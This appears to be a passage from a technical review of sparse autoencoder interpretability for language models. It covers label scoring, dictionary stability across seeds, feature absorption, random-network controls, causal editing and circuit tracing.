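Anthropic has trained dictionaries on a production model, and Paulo and colleagues extended the comparison to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of up to 262,000 features. In their tests on more than 500 features, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for random labels. Features also scored significantly higher than neurons. Because the tests might favour rarely active units, the researchers also scored neurons after keeping only the most active ones on each token. This raised the neurons' scores, but features still scored significantly higher.

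Automated labels bring in a second language model, whose mistakes affect the score. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, avoid this by using data sets that already have labels, such as news stories sorted by topic. They ask how well the activation of a single unit distinguishes the categories. If $p_c$ is the distribution of a unit's activations on category $c$, $M$ is the average of these distributions over all $k$ categories, and $H$ is entropy in bits, the unit's separability is

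$$\sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_c H(p_c)}{\log_2 k}}$$

This is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every category and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The table gives the averages for Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries have about 16,000 and 65,000 features, of which an average of 116 and 93, respectively, are active.

| Data set | Categories | Model's own coordinates | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
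|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The numerator of the formula is the number of bits that a unit's activation provides about the category when all categories are equally common. Identifying a news topic takes two bits. A unit with a score of 0.366 provides 0.27 bits, and one with a score of 0.709 provides about 1.0. The improvement is therefore almost fourfold in bits but only about twofold in score.

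The features also overlapped less than the coordinates. For parts of speech, all four categories shared about 38% of the most active coordinates, compared with about 18% of the most active features in the smaller dictionary. This separation also made features more useful for removing a concept when Fereidouni and colleagues reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target category. Features did better than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons with this method, but in only 19 of 40 when the researchers switched off the units associated with a concept.

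The paper's comparison of scores does not show that monosemantic features separate concepts better than MLP neurons do, because the model units it calls "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state that passes between layers. Cunningham and colleagues had already found such coordinates no better than random directions.

The score also favors rare features, because any unit active on only one category gets a 1. Some of these units may be truly specific, but a feature active on a single news story also gets a 1, whatever it represents. If 45% of the features in the smaller dictionary were active on only one news topic, and the rest scored no better than the coordinates, the average would be 0.65, the reported value. Wider dictionaries tend to have more rare features, which could account for some of their advantage.

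Finally, a unit can separate categories without representing any one of them. A unit with activations near 1 for sports, 2 for business, 3 for science and 4 for world news would score nearly perfectly, even though it responds to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues are willing to call such a unit monosemantic, but it is polysemantic by the usual definition.

### Beyond the strongest examples

A feature often looks more specific in its strongest examples than in the rest. When the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied is highly active, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. They warn that many polysemantic neurons also look monosemantic when judged only by their top examples, which is why Jermyn rated examples from the whole range of activations.

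Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on a feature's strongest examples were more specific than labels based on the whole range of activations, but missed more of the weaker ones. For one feature, the label from the strongest examples described buffers that separate or protect things and scored 0.74 on detection. The label from the whole range added the words "buff" and "Buffy", a television character, and scored 0.93. The second label is more accurate, but it describes a feature that responds to several unrelated things. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, even if the description has to list several meanings.

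Including weak examples can also make labels worse. Another feature's strongest examples were about food and leftovers, and a label describing that topic scored 0.89. The labelling model produced a vague description of prepositions and articles when given a sample of the whole range, and this label scored 0.54.

One defence of the usual practice is that strong activations matter most. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of the Arabic feature's total activity comes from Arabic text. This defence is weaker if the features that contribute most are harder to describe. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested this on more than 600 autoencoders. They gave a language model a feature's label and three passages on which the feature had low, medium and high activity, and asked it to rank the passages by activity,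 which random guessing would get right one time in six.

The model succeeded on 61.8% of the questions for the quarter of features that contributed most to total activation, and on 64.1% for the rest. It did worse on the dominant features in 65% of the autoencoders. The difference is small, and two of the seven designs showed no significant effect, but researchers still cannot assume that the most influential features are the clearest. The success rates also show that labels carry some information about how strongly a feature activates, as well as whether it activates.

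### One label for many features

A label can accurately predict a feature's activity without distinguishing it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts labelled by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label narrowed the choice from 722 features to the equivalent of about seven.

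Detection cannot reveal this problem because it never compares a feature with its neighbours. McCann proposes a test that compares two features that are often active on the same texts. The tester collects passages that activate only the first feature and passages that activate only the second. A scoring model tries to tell the two sets apart using the first feature's label. If the label fits both features equally well, the score is about 0.5. McCann has not yet run the test on real labels.

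Features can sometimes share a label for good reason. Some of the 101 features are in different models, and others are in different layers of the same model, where it makes sense for information about plural nouns to recur. Adding the layer to the label would distinguish many of them. The sample also contains many features for grammatical number, including 36 labelled "plural animate nouns" and 18 labelled "promotes plural verbs", so features chosen at random might share labels less often.

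Other shared labels are too short. The experts' notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing and particular positions in the sentence. Cunningham and colleagues describe three features that respond to apostrophes. One mainly helps the model predict a following "s", while the other two respond to apostrophes in expressions like "they'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophes" is accurate for all three, but more specific labels would distinguish them.

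A more specific label does not help if the dictionary has divided one concept arbitrarily. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature active on "the" and another active on possessive words such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, but adding either one to the model's activations changed the output in nearly the same way. Someone labeling the features by their inputs could describe both accurately and miss this similarity.

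### What the scores depend on

Labels often come with a score, which researchers use to compare dictionaries. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four parts of the procedure: the collection of texts, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

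Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but it was unreliable throughout, and its scores changed even when a label was only paraphrased. Scores for individual features were especially unstable. On three of the four tests, the ten best features in one random sample had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Average scores varied much less, and the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. The large average differences between features and neurons are therefore more trustworthy than a ranking of features or a small difference between two dictionaries.

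How software prepares the examples can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for features. On passages that activate the feature, the software marks only the tokens with strong activity. On the other passages, it marks tokens at random, but it sets the number of marks by counting weakly active tokens too. Inactive passages therefore have 3.6 marks on average, and active ones have 1.9. For 500 features in GPT-2, a rule based on the usual number of marks on inactive passages, without the label, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the labels.

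Chen found no sign that the language models were using this clue, so published rankings may still be right, but the flaw makes a high score alone poor evidence for a label. Chen also ran simulation on ordinary passages cut at random points, which removes the clue. For 49 features, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. The labels therefore contain information about when features are active, but they leave most of the variation in activity unexplained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with partly random components score 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a good label is not evidence that training discovered the feature.

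## Whether different dictionaries find the same features

If sparsity reveals features that a network really has, dictionaries trained separately on the same network should find the same features. Readable labels don't show that the features are real, because even dictionaries with partly random components get good labels. Researchers have therefore retrained dictionaries from new random starting weights, changed the dictionary size, tested whether training recovers a known dictionary used to generate artificial data, and replaced parts of the dictionary or the network with random numbers.

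### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed determines an autoencoder's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seed on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Features have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but it is far above chance, because the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would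 have a cosine of only about 0.15.

By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on a block of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features, but with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each one still had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that this share would never fall to zero.

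Many of the unmatched features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Anyone who trains a single dictionary will therefore miss some readable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to report stability across seeds and present a dictionary as one of several valid approximate decompositions.

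Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that suitable training choices can make dictionaries much more consistent. For two dictionaries of $m$ unit-length directions, they measure consistency as the average cosine under the best pairing $\pi$, ignoring signs:

$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\langle d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle\big|$$

TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features scored about 0.80 for consistency on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. Common features were the most consistent. The few that were active on more than 26,700 tokens per million averaged 0.96, while those active on fewer than about two per million averaged 0.51. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired features' labels from 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs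 below 0.11.

Song and colleagues' dictionaries probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's. An average cosine of 0.80 is not directly comparable to a 42% share of matched features, but about 83% of the pairs that Song and colleagues rated had a cosine above 0.58. Their dictionaries agreed more perhaps partly because they were half as wide, since Paulo and Belrose found that narrower dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each design that gave the highest consistency. The two studies disagree about which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK, while Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most stable. They compared designs on different models, so the rankings may not hold generally.

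Two dictionaries can disagree even if both contain the true features. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, the data had 80 true features and each dictionary had 160 entries. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. This could happen if the 80 entries for true features matched at about 0.95 and the 80 spare ones at about 0.59. When the dictionaries were too small, with 80 entries for 800 true features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

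More training data also improves agreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, the share of matched features rose from 2% to 29% for BatchTopK and from 28% to 47% for ReLU. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the larger run, so two dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well while sharing less than a third of their features.

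Even these figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of paired features, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that all started from one seed. The shared seed may partly explain why one study was able to match Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers.

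The features that fail to recur seem to matter less on average. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text, and each has little effect. As a group, though, they occupy much the same low-dimensional subspaces of activation space in every run. The axes within those subspaces differ between runs, even though sparsity was supposed to determine them. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several seeds to build more stable dictionaries that explained as much variance.

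### When the most important features fail to recur

Unstable features usually matter little, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an exception. It ranks features by how much setting each one to zero worsens the model's predictions. In five of the ten models tested, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features.

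The cause is a few enormous activations that early MLP blocks write into the residual stream. These activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention whatever their content. In the middle layers of the ten models, a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder has to reconstruct this component accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

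Suppose the first coordinate is this dominant direction and the activation is (100, 0). A feature with direction (1, 0) reconstructs it with an activation of 100. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) reconstruct it equally well with activations of 83.3 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Training a TopK autoencoder with a budget of 64 features does little to favor one solution over the other, so each run can settle on a different set of slanted directions. Setting the first slanted feature to zero leaves (50, −66.7), and setting the second to zero leaves (50, 66.7). Each feature therefore looks very important, because removing it causes a large error in the second coordinate, which should be zero. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

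An L1 penalty favours the single feature, whose activation is 100, over the two slanted features, whose activations add up to 167. Adding this penalty to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 6% to 95%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction outside the dominant direction by less than 1%. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised recurrence to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

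The same direction distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. However, massive activations don't explain the general disagreement between dictionaries. The slanted features make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and after the correction runs still shared 44–68% of all their features. The problem mostly affects researchers who study only the features ranked most important, as they often do when looking for circuits.

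### A more identifiable autoencoder

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask what would guarantee that two runs agree. They require both the dictionary and the codes to match, up to the order and sign of the features, because two runs with the same dictionary can still encode an activation differently. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), for example, the activation (2, 1) equals twice the first direction plus the second, and also the first direction plus 1.41 times the third. Both codes are exact and have two active features.

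Their theorem has four main conditions:

1. The reconstruction error is small.
2. The data cover the activation space densely enough.
3. Features that are active together have sufficiently different directions.
4. Features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

The third condition compares the length of a code with the length of its reconstruction. For any code $z$ that uses only features active on one or both of two typical inputs, it requires

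$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

If two such features have a cosine of $c$, the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2 and its reconstruction has a squared length of $2 - 2c$, so $\delta$ must be at least $c$. When all four conditions hold, the dictionaries and the codes nearly agree, and the remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to a TopK autoencoder. They first allowed negative activations, so that one feature can replace two with opposite directions. They then added a penalty that encourages the third condition, and finally added an encoder that refines its code over five steps. The table compares runs that differed only in their seeds. All the dictionaries have 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, and the autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M have 40 features active at a time. "Active-set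 overlap" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Direction similarity, synthetic | Active-set overlap, synthetic | Direction similarity, Pythia-160M | Active-set overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
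| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, combining all three changes made the runs almost identical. On Pythia, allowing negative activations helped most, raising the number of active features that two runs shared from roughly 23 to 31 out of 40. The five-step encoder reconstructed activations best but was slightly less stable than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues attribute this lower stability to difficulties in training. Even the five-step encoder's error was about 15% of the squared length of the activations, so we can infer little about these dictionaries from the theorem's guarantee for vanishing error. Greater stability did not clearly make the features more useful. Accuracy at detecting known concepts was about 0.91 for every design, and plain TopK did best at removing misleading correlations from a classifier.

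The fourth condition is a problem for language. It requires that, for every feature, there can be two inputs that share that feature and no other. But any two inputs that contain the word "short" also both contain a word that starts with S, so a dictionary with separate, accurate features for these two facts would violate the condition.

### Splitting and absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by the direction $s$ and everything else about the word "short" by $t$, where $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for "short" is then $s + t$. A dictionary with the directions $s$ and $t$ reconstructs it with two active features, each at strength 1. A dictionary with the directions $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it with only the second feature, at strength 1.41.

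Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second dictionary has a lower L0 on this word and a lower L1 penalty, 1.41 instead of 2. On other words that start with S, both dictionaries use the feature $s$ in the same way. The second dictionary therefore scores better on the objective at any positive penalty $\lambda$. A fixed limit on the number of active features also favors the second dictionary, because it can use the freed feature to represent something else. Unlike the merged features for French and accented words, this merged feature causes no errors, since "short" always starts with S.

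This is another case of feature absorption. The feature for "starts with S" is active on "sun" and "seven" but not on "short", where the narrower feature is active instead. An ordinary encoder can learn this easily. If the encoder row for the general feature is $s - t$, its dot product is 0 with "short", $s + t$, and 1 with any other S-word, $s + u$, as long as $u$ is perpendicular to $s$ and $t$. The feature's decoder direction still looks like a clean representation of the letter, but someone who used the feature to check whether the model had registered the first letter would get the wrong answer for "short". As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent.

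In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. For example, it might replace "starts with S" with separate features for nouns, verbs and names that start with S. Each of these could be interpretable, but none would represent all words that start with S.

Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less absorption than those trained on 500 million, as expected if the training objective rewards it. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason dictionaries trained from different seeds differ, because longer training increases absorption but also makes the dictionaries more alike.

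Splitting makes it hard to say how large a dictionary should be. Song and colleagues describe the ideal as a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. If such a set existed and autoencoders could find it, larger dictionaries would add missing features until none were left. Leask and colleagues tested this idea in work that Paulo and Belrose review, and found that a larger dictionary may instead replace one feature with several more specific ones. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions, and it broke them down into further features. "Plural subject", for example, might break down into "plural" and "subject". Dictionaries of different sizes therefore did not converge on one set of basic units. Paulo and Belrose suggest thinking of features as categories that people can keep dividing into narrower ones.

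Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka dictionaries, try to keep general and specific features together. Bussmann and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and they are among the designs that Ghosh and colleagues trained. In a nested dictionary with 16,384 features, the first 512 have to reconstruct each activation as well as they can without help from the rest. So do the first 1,536, the first 3,584 and the first 7,680, and finally the whole dictionary. If the first $m_j$ features produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}_{1:m_j}$, training minimises the total error

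$$\sum_j \big\|x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j}\big\|^2$$

under a limit on the number of active features.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 512 features and "short" is in the next group. If the general feature is active on "short", the first group reconstructs $s$ and misses only $t$, a squared error of 1. If the general feature is inactive, the group misses both, and the error is 2. With an L1 penalty, absorption would reduce the penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so it would no longer lower the total loss unless $\lambda$ exceeded 1.7. The remedy works only if the general feature is in an earlier group than the specific one, because absorption lowers the loss as much as before when both are in the same group.

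### Recovering a known dictionary

Synthetic data can show whether a method finds known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. It gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and average L0.

When all 3,200 true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, counting any with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. All three still explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic test, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of all features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost entirely the most common ones. Every design explained about 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary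 has found the true features.

This test is harder than the real task in one respect. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average-case limit for recovering codes is about 14 active features even when the dictionary is known, and the test used 20. For the dictionaries that the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B, the limit would be about 330, and they never allowed more than 320 active features. On the other hand, the artificial features were independent, unlike those in text. TopK succeeded, so the data contained enough information to identify the features, and the other designs must have failed for another reason.

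Nesting did not help in these tests, but the artificial features were not organized into the general and specific levels that nesting is meant to preserve. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.31 to 0.38 for Matryoshka autoencoders, the lowest of the four designs, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK.

Success can also depend on settings that nobody knows how to choose for a language model. In the synthetic test with 128 features that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, TopK's recovery collapsed when the budget was too large. In the same test, a method called Group Bias Adaptation recovered every feature when its settings covered the full range of feature frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the settings did not.

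Rescaling a network's activations can change which features an autoencoder finds. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the layer that turns a network's final activations into output scores. This layer stretches some directions more than others. If it stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much. Xiao and Wilson built data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions and trained autoencoders with and without this stretching. Undoing the stretch raised the average cosine with the true features from 0.50 to 0.84 when they had constructed the features before the stretch, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had constructed them after it. The autoencoders received the same information in every case, so the difference came from the scale of the coordinates, and researchers do not know which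 scale is right for a real model.

### Random dictionaries and random networks

No list of true features exists for a language model, but researchers can compare a trained dictionary with one whose training was restricted. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes three such controls. One fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains only the encoder. Another trains the decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder weights at random values and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

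The researchers trained all of these on 500 million tokens. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 active at a time. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept from one or five features, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing is the RAVEL score, which measures how well an edit changes one attribute of an entity without changing others.

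| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Explained variance distinguished trained dictionaries from the controls best. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained dictionaries did significantly better on that measure in all 30 comparisons, against 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing. Automated interpretability scores separated them poorly, since dictionaries whose directions stayed near their random start scored almost as high as trained ones. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, which helps explain why probing with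 a single feature is a weak test.

However, the paper's summary goes too far in saying that the controls "match" trained dictionaries, because directions that stay near a random start are not really random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept perpendicular to that point, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Raising the minimum cosine with the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the highest possible cosine with such a concept to 0.31 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Completely fixed directions from the same random distribution scored 0.562. Editing therefore seems to benefit from learned directions.

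The other two sites provide little evidence about editing. Trained dictionaries scored 0.51 to 0.53 there and the controls scored 0.48 to 0.52, so neither did much better than an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit scores 0.5 because it never changes the target attribute but always leaves the others alone.

Ordinary training may also leave directions close to where they began. One JumpReLU autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training (its final value was 0.86), but most of its directions had hardly moved. This is another reason to be cautious about agreement between dictionaries that started from the same seed.

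Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies they kept the trained token vectors, and in others they randomised those too. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that even repeats of the same word had unrelated vectors.

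A language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary and took the fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks, although it had reliably separated trained dictionaries from partly random ones. In the smallest models, label scores differed more clearly between trained and random networks, as Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer transformer.

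Random networks can have readable features because they preserve some of the text's structure. A random network usually gives "short" a similar activation each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a real feature for it, and a label can describe that feature perfectly, even though the network did not learn it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy data that random layers can make their inputs look sparser. Their results leave open whether dictionaries for trained models also find learned features. Earlier work on chess found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

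One measure did separate trained from random language models. Heap and colleagues took the texts that most strongly activated each feature and calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens. A feature active only on "short" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract properties. In random models, it stayed low because most features responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone isn't enough to show learning, because the control with inconsistent token vectors also had it. The evidence would be stronger if a feature responded to many different tokens and its label still predicted when it is active.

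## Whether the features are what the network computes with

A feature can play no part in the model's computation even if it recurs in every training run and has an accurate label. Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations, and later layers may not use everything those activations contain. To defend premise 4, researchers have to change the features and see what happens to the output.

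### Editing one feature

Ablation sets a feature to zero. If a model uses a "plural subject" feature to choose its verb, ablating the feature on "The secretaries near the cars" should lower the logit of "have" relative to "has". Steering strengthens a feature, usually by adding its direction to the activation. A third test replaces the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction to measure how much of the information that later layers use is in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied this test to their one-layer model.

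Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses, because another pathway may supply the same information, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. Steering can falsely suggest that the model uses a feature in a particular way, because a strong enough edit may change the output even if the model never does so, especially if the edited activation could not occur on any real text.

Reconstruction error complicates both tests. Suppose an activation $h$ has the code $z$, and the decoder rebuilds it as $b + Dz$, leaving an error $e = h - (b + Dz)$. If a researcher changes the code to $z'$ and passes $b + Dz'$ to the rest of the model, the edit deletes $e$ as well. The remedy is to add the error back:

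$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

For example, let $h = (3, 1.1)$ and $b = (1, 1)$, and let the only active feature have direction (1, 0) and strength 1.8. The reconstruction is (2.8, 1) and the error is (0.2, 0.1). Suppose the next layer reads only the second coordinate, which this feature cannot affect. Setting the feature to zero and passing on the decoder's output gives (1, 1). The next layer's input falls from 1.1 to 1, so the feature seems to matter. The error-preserving edit gives (1.2, 1.1), which leaves the next layer's input at 1.1.

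Keeping the error may make the test understate what the concept does. If the concept's true strength was 2, a remnant of 0.2 stays in the first coordinate after the ablation. The edited activation may also still be unnatural. Lamsiyah and colleagues list further controls, such as an equally large edit in a random direction, replacement values taken from real text, and checks on behaviour that the edit should not change.

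### An edit that works by an unused route

A well-controlled edit can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead. For example, the edit in the three-coordinate example produced a plural verb through a normally inactive coordinate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an apparent case of this in GPT-2 Small.

Given a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this behaviour to attention heads. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal and copy the other name. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8, which sits between the two groups.

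Makelov and colleagues searched that block's activations for a single direction carrying the order of the names. They optimised the direction so that copying its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would push the model towards the wrong name. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. Their main measure is the percentage by which an edit reduces the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. At 100%, the model on average no longer favours either name.

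| What the edit copies from the other sentence | Reduction in logit difference | Share of wrong names predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

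Copying the entire block slightly helped the model give the right answer, but copying one direction within the block removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on what it writes. Much of the direction's signal came from those dimensions. Without them, the direction's effect fell to 13.5%.

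Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the test and the evidence. They return to a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The third value carries the signal, since copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of that direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along that part changes the output only to 1.8, so the test rejects the correct direction.

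This result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it to length one would weaken the effect further, but rescaling restores the full change to 5. It does the same for the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network either way. Because the output is a single number, only one direction can affect it. The block in GPT-2 writes 768 numbers, which gives the test more information.

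Wu and colleagues also note that the edit made the model predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, compared with success rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. They see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to a signal, so a component that shifts the logits halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

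Comparing the direction with the whole block is the most informative test. If copying the direction changes the output but copying the whole block does not, then either the direction acts through a route that is normally unused, or the rest of the block normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues consider systematic cancellation unlikely, because they expect to find such directions in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would treat a confirmed case as an interesting fact about the network rather than an illusion. On either view, the edit's success doesn't show that this block normally helps choose the name.

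Sparse autoencoders are less prone to this problem at first, because their features are learned for reconstruction rather than for their effect on an answer. The risk returns when a researcher searches thousands of features for the one that steers the model best.

### Circuit tracing

One way to check the route is to map it from input to output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but helps to imitate the MLP block in that layer and in every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features and the imitated output are

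$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

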